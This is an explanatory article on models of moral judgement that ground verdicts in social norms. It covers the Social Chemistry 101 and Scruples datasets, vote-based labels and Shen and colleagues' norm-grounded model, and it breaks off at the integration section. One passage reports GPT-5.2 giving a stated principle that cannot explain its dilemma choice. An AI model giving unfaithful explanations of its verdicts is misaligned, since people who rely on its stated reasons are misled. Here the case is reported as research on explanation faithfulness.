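# Computational models of moral judgement that ground situations in social norms

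## What it means to judge a situation by its social norms

Computational models of moral judgement are programs that take a description of what somebody did and return a judgement, such as "wrong" or "acceptable". They belong to machine ethics, the study of how machines could recognise and follow ethical standards. Most recent ones come from researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Some of these programs first find or generate the social norms relevant to the events, then use those norms to judge whether anyone did wrong.

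Suppose a narrator punches a friend who stole from them. If the text mentioned only the punch, the norm that it is bad to punch people would probably be enough to judge the narrator, but the theft makes other norms relevant. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) lists four norms that this situation brings to mind: it is unacceptable to injure a person, people should not steal from others, it is bad to betray a friend, and it is OK to want to take revenge. The norm against injury counts against the narrator. The norms against theft and betrayal count against the friend, and the norm about revenge partly excuses the narrator's anger.

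Shen, Geng and Jiang (2022), in *Social Norms-Grounded Machine Ethics in Complex Narrative Situation*, use the same example and argue that the norms about betrayal and revenge outweigh the others, making the narrator morally okay. This is debatable, because the revenge norm covers only *wanting* revenge, not taking it. A reader could accept all four sentences and still blame the narrator for the punch. Listing the norms makes it easier to see what people disagree about, but someone or something still has to weigh them.

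A *social norm* is a shared, usually unwritten expectation about how people should behave. It differs from law, which has written rules, penalties and officials who apply them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* notes. It also differs from habit. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but not because others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm provided that they expect others to follow it and believe others think it ought to be followed. Norms in this sense cover both serious matters, such as theft, and minor ones, such as how loudly to talk.

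A *rule of thumb* is a social norm written as one sentence that joins an action to a judgement of it. In "It's rude to run the blender at 5am", an example from Forbes and colleagues, the action is running the blender at 5am and the judgement is "rude". The *situation* is the text to be judged, which can be anything from a single sentence to a story of several paragraphs. *Norm grounding* means linking the events in a situation to the relevant social norms. The *verdict* is the final label the system gives, such as "narrator wrong" or "other wrong".

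A *contested case* is a situation on which human judges disagree, often because several norms apply and support different judgements. Researchers can measure the disagreement by counting votes. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, collected stories from an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong and other members vote. One narrator shut the door on a salesperson without letting him speak. All seven recorded votes blamed the salesperson, so the case was not contested, even though the narrator's friend had called shutting the door rude. Shen and colleagues treat a case as hard if agreement is 80% or lower.

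### Two steps or one

A one-step system maps the text of a situation, *S*, directly to a verdict, *y*. It learns the probability of *y* given *S* from many labelled examples, and no part of its design corresponds to a norm.

A two-step system first produces a set of norms *C* from *S*, then estimates the probability of *y* given both *S* and *C*. It can retrieve the norms from a stored collection, generate new ones with a language model, or derive them from more general rules. Shen and colleagues chose to generate them, because people describe events in many different ways and the stored collections contain too few norms to match them all. For the punching story, the first step should yield something like the four norms above. The second step then produces a verdict from the story and the norms.

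Shen and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in the first step carry over into the second. If the generator misses the theft and returns only norms about punching, the classifier may do worse than it would with no norms at all. Processing every norm along with the story also takes far more computation.

### Terms from machine learning

Most of these systems start from a *pre-trained language model*, a neural network that has learned patterns of word use from a large body of general text. Researchers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples. The pre-trained models BERT and RoBERTa recur in this literature.

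The model represents text as *vectors*, which are long lists of numbers. After training, passages with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. A program can therefore compare a sentence from a story with a norm by doing arithmetic on their vectors.

A *classifier* picks one label from a fixed set. It computes a raw score *z* for each label, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

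$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "other wrong", "narrator wrong" and "nobody wrong" become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lourie and colleagues point out an ambiguity in such probabilities that matters for contested cases. An output of 0.5 can mean either a 50% chance that everyone will choose the label or certainty that half of people will.

*Natural language inference* is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. "I punched my friend" entails "I hit someone", contradicts "I have never hit anyone" and is neutral towards "My friend owns a dog". A norm-based system can use a model trained for this task to check whether a norm is relevant to a sentence in the story.

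*Macro-F1* is a score from 0 to 100 that averages performance over all labels equally, so rare labels count as much as common ones. For each label, precision is the share of the system's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the label's true cases that the system finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Suppose a program must give each of 100 stories one of five labels, and it always answers "other wrong", which is correct for 70 of them. Its accuracy is 70%. For "other wrong" its precision is 0.70 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.82. The other four labels score zero, so the macro-F1 is 0.82 ÷ 5, or about 0.16, which is 16 on the 100-point scale. On the real forum stories, a baseline by Lourie and colleagues that ignored the text and used only label frequencies scored 16.1.

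### Why researchers added a norm step

The first of Shen and colleagues' two complaints about one-step classifiers is that they do badly on dilemmas. When Lourie and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the forum stories, it reached a macro-F1 of 30.5, compared with 49.0 for human judges. They estimated that a perfect predictor of community opinion would score 70.7. On the much easier task of picking the less ethical of two briefly described actions, their best model scored 78.3 and humans scored 80.4.

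Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of basic knowledge about social norms. Lourie and colleagues suspected instead that the models had learned simple ethical judgements fairly well but had more trouble following complicated stories, and the contrast between the two tasks is some evidence for their view. If they are right, giving the classifier a list of norms should help mainly where the list also helps it identify the relevant events.

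The second complaint is that a one-step classifier is a black box that gives no reason for its verdict. The forum stories used to train it average about 410 tokens (words or word fragments), and each is labelled only as a whole, so the training data do not show which event or norm decided the verdict.

The first complaint is now less convincing, because direct judgement is no longer obviously weak on brief cases. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, general language models with no separate norm step. The models matched the majority of human annotators on 88% to 89% of the questions. The researchers picked short, clear items, so the result is little evidence of how the models would do on long, tangled stories.

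The complaint about reasons has held up better. In one part of the same study, annotators who judged an act wrong also chose their reasons from ten principles, including harm, promise-keeping and respect. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two annotators' choices as the number of principles both had picked divided by the number either had picked. The three leading models overlapped more with one another (0.69 on average) than with humans (0.35). Pairs of humans averaged only 0.42. People who agree on a verdict often cite different reasons for it, so a system that names norms has no single correct list to aim at.

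### Plausible and faithful explanations

A *norm-level explanation* of a verdict names the norms said to lie behind it. Such an explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the verdict. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on keeping these two properties distinct. They give the example of a system that reaches a decision and then has another component write a justification that imitates human ones, which makes the justification plausible but doesn't guarantee that it is faithful. They consider this dangerous when people act on the explanation, as when a judge relies on a program's stated reasons for predicting that a defendant will reoffend.

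*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma given to GPT-5.2, in which a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight and explained that, with the numbers equal, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. The principle would pass as a norm-level explanation, but it cannot have decided the first answer, because following it would have meant going straight both times.

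Explanations can still be informative despite one such case. Mayne and colleagues asked other models to predict how a model would answer a slightly altered question, with and without seeing its explanation for the original answer. Across 18 models, the explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. Only one of the seven datasets concerned moral dilemmas, so these rates may not hold for moral verdicts in general.

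A two-step system produces the norms before the verdict, but this order doesn't guarantee that the verdict depends on the norms. The classifier also reads the story and could reach its verdict from that alone. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that built-in interpretability is only a claim until somebody tests it. One test they describe is erasure, which removes whatever the explanation singles out as important and checks whether the decision changes. For a norm-grounded system, that would mean deleting or replacing the cited norms while leaving the story unchanged. Asking people whether the norms look sensible measures how plausible the norms are, not whether the classifier used them. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful and would prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness.

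### Describing morality and prescribing it

A claim is *descriptive* if it is about what people judge to be right, and *prescriptive* if it is about what is right. "Most members of this forum would blame the friend" is descriptive, and a person can accept it without blaming the friend. Forbes and colleagues, Lourie and colleagues, and Shen and colleagues all present their work as descriptive.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, criticise Delphi, a model trained on a large set of crowdsourced moral judgements. They argue that a program that answers "it's wrong" is issuing a prescription, wherever its training data came from. They add that a description of many people's morals can be expected to contain disagreement, but a single guide to conduct cannot contradict itself. The objection has less force against a system that predicts how a community's votes will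 divide, as Lourie and colleagues proposed. It has more force against some of the uses Shen and colleagues suggest, such as filtering out unethical sentences generated by a chatbot, because such a filter enforces the norms it learned.

Systems can also be divided by method into *bottom-up* systems, which learn morality from many human judgements of cases, and *top-down* systems, which derive judgements from principles fixed in advance. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, summarises the usual criticisms: top-down systems are rigid and cope poorly with cases their designers did not foresee, while bottom-up systems absorb the biases of the people they learn from and offer no transparent justification. Systems that generate norms from crowdsourced rules of thumb are bottom-up, even though a rule of thumb looks like a principle, because ordinary people wrote the rules in response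 to particular situations. The norm step is partly meant to supply the justification that bottom-up systems lack.

Rule-based systems instead start from principles that people have written down, and often use formal logic to reach a verdict. Story-based systems learn from narratives that already mark good and bad conduct. Lourie and colleagues report that one group drew 1,387 examples of right and wrong responses to everyday situations from the children's comic *Goofus & Gallant*.

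## Social Chemistry 101 and Scruples, the human judgements behind the systems

Norm-grounded systems need two kinds of human data. Social Chemistry 101 supplies norms matched to situations, and Scruples supplies verdicts on whole stories. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released both in 2020. Shen and colleagues trained their norm generator on Social Chemistry 101 and tested their judgement model on Scruples. Both collections later went into the Norm Bank, Delphi's training data.

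### How workers wrote the rules of thumb

Forbes and colleagues gathered 104,000 situations, each a single sentence or title. About 32,000 were post titles from a confessions forum on Reddit, and 30,000 were titles from another Reddit forum, "Am I the Asshole". Another 30,000 were sentences from ROCStories, a collection of short everyday stories, and 12,000 were headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. The forums and the column mostly supply conflicts, while ROCStories adds milder situations, such as a husband surprising his wife with plane tickets.

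Crowd workers read one situation at a time and wrote one to five rules of thumb for it, as if explaining good and bad behaviour to a five-year-old. Every rule had to make sense to someone who had not read the situation. Rules for the same situation had to express different ideas, so a worker could not write both that avoiding chores is irresponsible and that doing them is responsible.

The level of generality was the hardest requirement to check. For a situation about not tipping a cashier, Forbes and colleagues reject "Not tipping a cashier last Tuesday is rude" as too specific and "It's rude to be cheap" as too vague, but accept "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores". A norm-grounded system needs rules that are general enough to apply to new stories but specific enough not to fit almost all of them.

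The workers wrote 292,000 rules averaging ten words each, about 260,000 of them unique. Workers then broke the rules down along 12 dimensions. The table shows this breakdown for "It is bad to betray a friend", one of the four rules for the punching story. The answers in the last column are illustrations, not entries copied from the dataset.

| Dimension | What the worker records | Answer for this rule |
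| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | The behaviour, written out in words | Betraying a friend |
| Target of the rule | The character who should heed it | The friend |
| Character for the action | The person the action fits best | The friend |
| Taking the action | Five options, from "explicitly not" to "explicit" | Probable |
| Social judgement | Five options, from "very bad" to "very good" | Bad |
| Agreement with the rule | Five bands, from about 1% of people to over 90% | Over 90% |
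| Agreement with the judgement of the action | The same five bands | Over 90% |
| Moral foundations | Any of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, each paired with its opposite | Loyalty/betrayal |
| Legality | Illegal, tolerated or dependent on circumstances, or legal | Legal |
| Cultural pressure | Five options, from strong pressure against to strong pressure for | Strong pressure against |
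| Category | Morality, social norm, advice, or "it is what it is" | Morality |
| Agency | Something a person does, or something that happens to them | Something a person does |

Workers recorded the judgement each rule expresses, even if they disagreed with it, and used the agreement bands to show their doubts, so the dataset can include controversial rules and mark them as such. Workers rated some actions as morally good or bad but felt no cultural pressure about them, and they felt strong pressure about some actions that they rated as morally neutral. Some rules received several breakdowns, which brought the total to 365,000 breakdowns and more than 4.5 million individual annotations.

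### Generating rules for new situations

The Neural Norm Transformer is a family of pre-trained language models, including GPT-2, BART and T5, that Forbes and colleagues fine-tuned on this collection. They turned each label into a special word, joined the situation, the labels and the rule into one string, and trained the model to predict the string piece by piece. By leaving out different parts of the string, they taught one model to write a rule for a situation, predict a rule's labels, and write a rule to fit labels chosen in advance. The last task is to model $p(r \mid s, b)$, the probability of a rule *r* given a situation *s* and labels *b*. For the punching story, labels for the friend and the loyalty foundation should lead to a rule about betrayal, while labels for the narrator and harm should lead to one about injury.

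Human raters scored the relevance of the generated rules from 1 to 3 on situations the models had not seen in training. When the models chose their own labels, T5's rules averaged 2.78, BART's 2.60 and those of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, 2.53. Copying a rule from the most similar training situation scored 2.00, and picking a rule at random scored 1.25. This supports Shen and colleagues' decision to generate norms instead of retrieving them. Most of the ability came from general pre-training, since a GPT-2 XL that started from random weights and learned only from Social Chemistry 101 scored 1.37.

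The models were worse at following labels chosen for them. Forbes and colleagues measured this with micro-F1, which pools all decisions, so common labels count most. GPT-2 XL scored 0.90 on agency and 0.79 on moral foundations, but random rules scored 0.84 and 0.75, so these scores overstate how well it followed the labels. On social judgement it scored 0.51, against 0.27 for random rules. Social judgement is probably the most important label for a system that bases verdicts on norms, since a rule with the right action but the wrong judgement would push the verdict the wrong way. Some of the errors may be small, such as "bad" in place of "very bad".

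Raters also scored each rule by itself, so a model could get a high relevance score by writing five sensible rules about punching and never mentioning the theft. Because the situations were one sentence long, the scores are weak evidence of how well a model would find the norms in a story of several paragraphs.

### Forum stories and paired actions

For Scruples, Lourie and colleagues used the full stories from "Am I the Asshole", not just the titles. Commenters on the forum vote by writing a set of initials and usually a reason. The main part of Scruples, Anecdotes, has 32,766 stories from November 2018 to April 2019, with 626,714 votes. The median story has eight votes.

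| Initials | Meaning on the forum | Label in Scruples | Share of votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YTA | You're the asshole | Author wrong | 29.8% |
| NTA | Not the asshole | Other wrong | 54.4% |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | Everybody wrong | 4.8% |
| NAH | No assholes here | Nobody wrong | 8.9% |
| INFO | Not enough info | More information needed | 2.1% |

A vote for "more information needed" means the voter thinks the story leaves out something necessary for a verdict. Scruples treats it as a fifth verdict. A model that outputs this label is predicting that readers will find the story incomplete, which is different from having low confidence in a prediction of how they will vote.

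Scruples translates "not the asshole" as "other wrong", which is a little loose. In one story the narrator doesn't tip when picking up takeaway food, and three of five voters sided with the narrator. Scruples records these as votes against the "other", although the only other people in the story are cashiers who scoffed or gave dirty looks. Some of the voters may have meant only that the narrator did nothing wrong.

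The second part of Scruples, called Dilemmas, pairs short actions taken from the story titles. For each pair, five workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk chose the less ethical action. In one pair, all five thought that asking a family to quieten their toddler in a library was worse than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Lourie and colleagues report 10,000 pairs, but the files that Shen and colleagues used contain 28,296. The pairing is random, so the two actions are often unrelated. The pairs are seldom dilemmas in the usual sense of one person facing two conflicting duties.

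The two collections overlap because the forum titles in Social Chemistry 101 come from the Scruples data. The training data of a norm generator trained on Social Chemistry 101 may therefore include the titles of some stories later used as test cases. That data would not include the votes, which Forbes and colleagues left out.

### What happens to a divided vote

One narrator asked whether it was wrong to keep quiet about a friend cheating on his wife. Seven voters blamed the narrator and eight blamed the other party. The majority label is "other wrong", the same as for the story of the salesperson at the door, where the vote was seven to none. The label doesn't show the seven dissenting votes, and it would have been reversed if one of the eight voters had changed sides.

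A *soft label* records the share of judgements each label received: 0.47 for "author wrong", 0.53 for "other wrong" and zero for the rest. This has a large effect on training. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. With a soft label, the loss is averaged over all the labels, weighted by their shares. If a model gives "other wrong" a probability of 0.99 and "author wrong" 0.01, its loss is about 0.01 with the majority label, close to the minimum of zero. With the soft label its loss is about 2.17, which it could reduce to 0.69 by predicting the actual split.

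But soft labels discard the number of votes. Eight votes out of 15 and 8,000 out of 15,000 give the same shares, though the larger vote is much better evidence of what the community thinks. Lourie and colleagues replace the softmax at the end of the network with a Dirichlet-multinomial layer, which uses the counts themselves. This layer also deals with an ambiguity they identified in softmax probabilities, which don't distinguish a divided community from an uncertain model.

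The layer turns each raw score *z* into a positive number, $\alpha_j = e^{z_j}$. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible ways for the community to split. The predicted share for each label is

$$\text{predicted share}_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{\sum_k \alpha_k}$$

which is the same value that softmax would give. The sum of the alphas adds something new: the higher it is, the more certain the model is about the split.

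With only two labels, alphas of 1 and 1 predict an even split on average, and so do alphas of 50 and 50. Alphas of 1 and 1 represent complete uncertainty about how people will divide, so every result from 0–15 to 15–0 is equally likely, at about 6% each. Alphas of 50 and 50 represent confidence that the community is evenly divided. They give the 7–8 result an 18% chance and a unanimous vote against the narrator less than a 0.01% chance. Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the counts that occurred, so confidence in an even split raises the training score on the cheating story but lowers it sharply on a story with a unanimous vote.

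The Allen Institute for AI's demonstration page, *Norms*, shows real outputs. For a two-sentence story about never texting friends back, the alphas add up to only 2.9. The predicted share for "author wrong" is 40%, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, so the prediction of how the forum would vote is quite uncertain. When comparing volunteering at a school with fighting with a sibling, the model predicts that 96% of people will call fighting worse, with a standard deviation of about 6 points.

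The Dirichlet layer improved predictions slightly, reducing RoBERTa's test cross-entropy on the anecdotes from 1.046 to 1.030. Lourie and colleagues estimate that a perfect predictor would reach 0.742. Plain soft labels matched the layer's cross-entropy of 1.027 on the development data, which is used for tuning. They also had a higher macro-F1 there, at 34.6, than the Dirichlet layer (29.6) or majority labels (27.8). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on all the votes. The Dirichlet layer's advantage is that it reports two kinds of uncertainty separately.

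Lourie and colleagues also tried to find out why people disagree. They asked 1,000 more workers about 20 of the paired actions and looked for a few underlying moral traits that would account for the different answers. The traits explained little of the variation. This may be partly because the actions were paired at random, which made many of the comparisons arbitrary.

### Why people score 49.0 on the anecdotes

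Humans scored 49.0 on the anecdotes, against 80.4 on the paired actions. The anecdote score measures how well a person's verdict matches the forum's most common one, so a low score doesn't mean that people are bad at judging stories. Someone who sides with the seven voters in the cheating story, for example, counts as wrong.

Other causes lie in the scoring. An anecdote has five possible labels and a pair has two, so random guessing based on label frequencies scores 19.1 on the anecdotes and 50.5 on the pairs. People beat guessing by 29.9 points on both tasks. "Everybody wrong" and "more information needed" also count for a fifth of the macro-F1 score each, although together they make up only 7% of the votes. With a median of eight votes per story, chance often decides which label gets the most votes.

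The human score is therefore a poor upper limit for a model. A model that has learned how the forum usually votes could beat an individual person without having better moral judgement. In these early tests, models still scored well below the human score on the anecdotes, and Shen and colleagues' norm-grounded system later reached 37.3. Lourie and colleagues prefer to compare models with the score they estimate a perfect predictor would get, 70.7 on the anecdotes and 84.6 on the pairs. They estimate the range of true splits that could have produced each story's votes, sample splits from that range, and score them as if they were predictions. The method assumes that the votes are independent.

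### Whose norms the data record

The 137 workers behind Social Chemistry 101 were 89% white and 55% women, and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years. Forbes and colleagues limit their claims to English-speaking cultures in North America. They had 50 workers annotate each of 400 rules, and found that women, city dwellers and people in Democratic-voting states tended to expect wider agreement with the rules. The differences were small, but differences within a mostly white, American group don't show how people elsewhere would answer.

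The forum's members are anonymous, but many state their age and gender when telling a story. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy in the r/AmITheAsshole*, found 105,376 users who had done so. About 69% were women, and the median year of birth was 1998. People who disclose these details may differ from those who don't, but the voters in Scruples were probably younger and more often female than the general public.

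Verdicts vary with who votes. Across 126,716 comments, Hou and colleagues found that commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to clear an author of their own gender, after adjusting for the post's topic, length and popularity. The difference grew to 5.4 points when the commenter shared the author's gender but not the other party's. *Morality in The Mundane*, a study of the reasons commenters give, cites an earlier finding that forum users judge young and male authors more harshly. These are correlations, and men and women may post about different kinds of conduct even within one topic. But a model trained on the votes could learn to treat an author's gender as relevant to blame, which few people would accept as a norm.

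Lourie and colleagues warn in the notes accompanying the data that the forum's norms do not represent those of other communities and are not necessarily the right ones for any application.

### Whether forum votes are independent

Lourie and colleagues counted only comments that replied directly to the story, partly to make the votes more independent. The reply box is above the other comments, but a member can scroll down and read them before voting.

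Counting comments avoids a worse problem, which is that early votes can shape the forum's official verdict. The most upvoted comment decides that verdict, according to *Morality in The Mundane*. The eventual top comment appeared an average of 14.5 minutes after the story, according to figures for late 2022 and early 2023 on the web page *amitheasshole flairs*, whereas the official verdict comes after 18 hours. Early comments therefore have longer to collect upvotes. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) describes Reddit votes as susceptible to path dependency, meaning that early votes can influence later ones. The forum also awards points towards a rank for writing the top comment, which gives members some reason to say what they expect others to like.

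Announcing the official verdict doesn't seem to make people agree with it. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (Goglia, Vega and Gandelli, 2025) compared comments from before and after the announcement in over 6,000 threads. Later commenters gave fewer verdicts. They stayed on the majority's positive or negative side but tended to move away from its exact verdict. This is weak evidence that people judge independently, because those who join a thread a day late may be unusual, and any influence from the early comments would already have happened.

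*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a randomised experiment. In it, 2,159 people each read two forum stories from a set of 135. For each story, they said whether the story's author was at fault and how confident they were, then answered again after seeing information about the forum's response. One group saw how the forum's verdicts had split, another saw what share of the comments on each side sounded certain, as classified by a language model, and a third saw both. A control group picked a topic for the story instead of seeing this information.

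A judgement counted as weakened if the participant changed the verdict or became less confident. This happened to 5.3% of judgements in the control group, 15.9% among people who saw the split, 10.6% among those who saw the certainty figures and 12.1% among those who saw both. People who learned from the split that they were in the minority weakened their judgements 27.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those in the majority. Seeing the split also made some people more confident. Among participants with room to move up the confidence scale, 25.9% of those who saw the split did so, compared with 8.6% of the control group.

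The displays contained no arguments or new facts about the story, so knowing what others think is enough to shift some of these judgements. Forum members can see much more than this before they vote. But the participants had already committed to an answer, and Chen and colleagues deliberately chose mostly divided stories, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the votes in Scruples influenced one another. If the influence was substantial, some lopsided votes reflect who commented first, and the estimate of 70.7 for a perfect predictor is too high.

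Vote counts also leave out how certain each side sounds, which affected how people responded in the experiment. The majority usually sounded more certain when the minority made up less than about 30% of commenters, but in closely divided stories either side could. Among majority participants who saw both the vote counts and each side's certainty, 4.0% weakened their position when their side was at least as certain as the other, and 11.7% did when it was less certain. Chen and colleagues suggest that confident allies may also help a minority hold out. The comparison offers little support for this, since the rates for minority participants were 18.1% and 20.3%, a difference that could easily be chance.

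A soft label of 60% to 40% is the same whether the smaller group was sure of its view or hesitant. The Dirichlet layer doesn't recover this difference, because it represents the model's confidence about how the votes will split. To learn how firmly people hold a judgement, a model would need the wording of their comments as well as their votes.

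## How the 2022 Norm-supported Ethical Judgment model works

Shen and colleagues' Norm-supported Ethical Judgment model combines two neural networks. A norm generator, trained on Social Chemistry 101, writes several norms for each sentence of a story. A judging network, trained on the votes in Scruples, then turns the story and its norms into a verdict. The judging network has three stages. Alignment scores how relevant each norm is to its sentence, integration mixes the norms into the vectors for that sentence, and selective judgement turns the result into a label.

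### Generating norms instead of looking them up

Searching Social Chemistry 101 by keyword would work poorly for forum stories because their wording varies so much. "I punched my friend", "I gave him a black eye" and "he ended up on the floor" share almost no words. Comparing vectors instead of words helps with differences in phrasing, but a search can still only return rules that somebody has already written.

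Shen and colleagues instead use a knowledge model, which is a language model that learns from a collection of facts or rules and then writes new ones. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) had already done this for everyday knowledge in *COMET*. They trained a model on triples such as ("take a nap", "causes", "have energy") and had it complete new ones. On a collection of 877,000 triples about social events, its completions scored 15.1 on BLEU-2, a measure of the words and word pairs shared with human-written answers. Copying the answer from the most similar stored event scored 6.6.

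A drawback of generating norms is that the result may be one nobody has ever written or would accept, and the judging network receives it in the same form as a good norm. By contrast, a person wrote every stored rule, and other people can rate it.

### Writing an action and rating it

The generator splits a norm into an action and a judgement of that action. For "I punched my friend because he stole from me", it might write "betraying a friend" and rate it "bad". The rating uses Social Chemistry 101's five-point scale of social judgement. Forbes and colleagues sometimes plot these ratings as numbers from −2 to 2, but warn that the steps are not equally spaced.

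The generator is a fine-tuned version of BART, a pre-trained model that Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced. BART's encoder processes the whole input at once, so its vector for a word can reflect the words on both sides. The decoder then generates the output one token at a time, using the encoder's vectors and the tokens generated so far. In pre-training, Lewis and colleagues blanked out 30% of the tokens in each document, often replacing several words with a single blank, and shuffled the sentences. BART learned to restore the original text, which is useful preparation for a task that takes one text as input and produces another.

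The probability of an action *a* for a sentence *s* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(a \mid s) = \prod_t p(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, s)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action's token at position *t*. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the actions that people wrote for similar situations.

A classifier then rates the action. It uses *d*, the decoder's vector for the last token:

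$$p(j \mid a, s) = \text{softmax}(W d)$$

Here *j* is one of the five ratings, and *W* is a learned table of numbers that converts *d* into five raw scores. The last token is the right one to use because each decoder position has access only to itself and earlier positions. Lewis and colleagues classify texts in the same way, adding an extra token at the end so that its vector can depend on everything before it.

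Rating the action after writing it may avoid one weakness of the Neural Norm Transformer, which often failed to write a rule matching a judgement chosen in advance. Here the classifier only has to label existing text. It can still mislabel an action, and a relevant action with the wrong rating could mislead the judging network more than an irrelevant action would.

Unlike the full breakdowns in Social Chemistry 101, an action and a rating also don't record who did what. "Stealing from others: bad" doesn't identify the thief, so the judging network has to infer from the story that it was the friend.

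### Drawing several different norms

Shen and colleagues generate *K* norms for each sentence, with *K* set to 5 or 3, because one norm would often be too few. The example sentence describes a punch and a theft, and a norm about only one of them leaves out half of the dispute. A 20-sentence story gets 100 norms when *K* is 5 and 60 when *K* is 3.

If the generator always chose the most probable next token, it would write the same action every time. Beam search, which keeps several high-probability drafts during generation, produces different actions, but they are often small variations on one idea. Sampling the next token at random, in proportion to its probability, gives more variety. But a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and the very unlikely ones have enough combined probability that sampling sometimes picks one. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*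 (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that long passages from GPT-2 became repetitive with beam search and incoherent with unrestricted sampling.

Their solution, nucleus sampling, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. It divides each of these probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1, and draws the next token from the set. The set is small when the model gives a few tokens most of the probability and larger when many continuations are reasonable. Norms are too short for long loops of repeated text, so the benefit here is mainly variety.

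Suppose, as an invented example, that the generator gives these probabilities for the first word of an action: "punching" 0.45, "hurting" 0.25, "stealing" 0.15 and "getting" 0.08, with thousands of other words sharing the remaining 0.07. With a threshold of 0.9, nucleus sampling keeps the four named words, which total 0.93. The probability of "stealing" becomes 0.15 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.16. The chance of getting at least one action that starts with "stealing" is 41% in three draws and 58% in five. The generator can therefore miss the theft, even though it is half of the story.

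Sampling more candidates also produces more bad ones. In Bosselut and colleagues' tests on social events, human judges accepted 77.5% of completions when the model wrote only its most probable one, 53.3% when it sampled five, and 43.6% when it sampled ten from a wider choice of words. The judges accepted only 86.2% of human-written answers, so the model's errors don't account for all the rejections. The rates for norms may differ, but the trade-off is the same, so the judging network needs a way to filter out irrelevant norms.

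### Three modules in a fixed order

The judging network follows the design of neural module networks, which divide a task among small networks that each do one job. It most closely follows a system that answers questions about paragraphs, which Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2020) describe in *Multi-Step Inference for Reasoning Over Paragraphs*. In one example, the system must decide which of two kinds of flower is likely to have brightly coloured petals. It uses a background passage explaining that such petals attract pollinators and a second passage stating which flowers rely on animals to spread pollen. One module selects the important parts of a text, another connects them with a different text, and the last scores the possible answers.

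Earlier module networks chose a new arrangement of modules for each question. Liu and colleagues used one fixed arrangement because most of their questions needed the same steps, and Shen and colleagues also use a fixed arrangement. In their model, the general norms serve as the background passage, the story supplies the particular facts, and the verdict is the answer.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, the modules raised the share of exactly correct answers from 59.7% to 67.8% on the development questions. On the official test questions, which called for different kinds of answers, they raised it only from 55.4% to 57.8%. So a design like this can help, but the gain may depend on how closely new cases resemble the training data.

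### Alignment: scoring relevance

The alignment module compares each norm with the sentence it came from. A pre-trained encoder first produces a vector for every token. Averaging the vectors for the sentence gives a single vector *u*, and doing the same for norm *k* gives $v_k$. The module joins these two vectors and the difference between them into one longer vector:

$$m_k = [\,u;\; v_k;\; |u - v_k|\,]$$

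The semicolons mean that the lists of numbers are placed end to end, and $|u - v_k|$ is the size of the difference at each position. In simplified form, the relevance score is then

$$r_k = \sigma(w \cdot m_k + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where *w* is a learned vector of weights and *b* is a learned number. Multiplying each entry of $m_k$ by its weight and adding everything up gives a raw score, and the function σ squeezes that score into the range from 0 to 1. Each norm gets its own score, and the scores do not have to add up to 1. All of a sentence's norms can be relevant, or none of them.

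*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) uses the same pattern of two averaged vectors and their difference. Without further training, the similarity of BERT's averaged vectors had a correlation of 54.8 with human ratings across seven collections of sentence pairs, where 100 is perfect agreement. Training the model on natural language inference raised the correlation to 74.9. An alignment module that used the encoder's vectors without such training would probably give poor relevance scores.

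Averaging also loses detail. "My friend punched me" and "I punched my friend" contain nearly the same words, so their averages may be close even though the culprit is different. In another of Reimers and Gurevych's tests, models rated how similar two arguments about gun control, gay marriage or the death penalty were. When the models had trained on all three topics, comparing averaged vectors worked about as well as giving BERT both arguments together (74.1 against 74.8). On a topic missing from the training data, the averaged vectors did worse (50.7 against 57.2). Relevance scores may likewise be less reliable for unusual stories.

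### Integration: mixing the norms into the story

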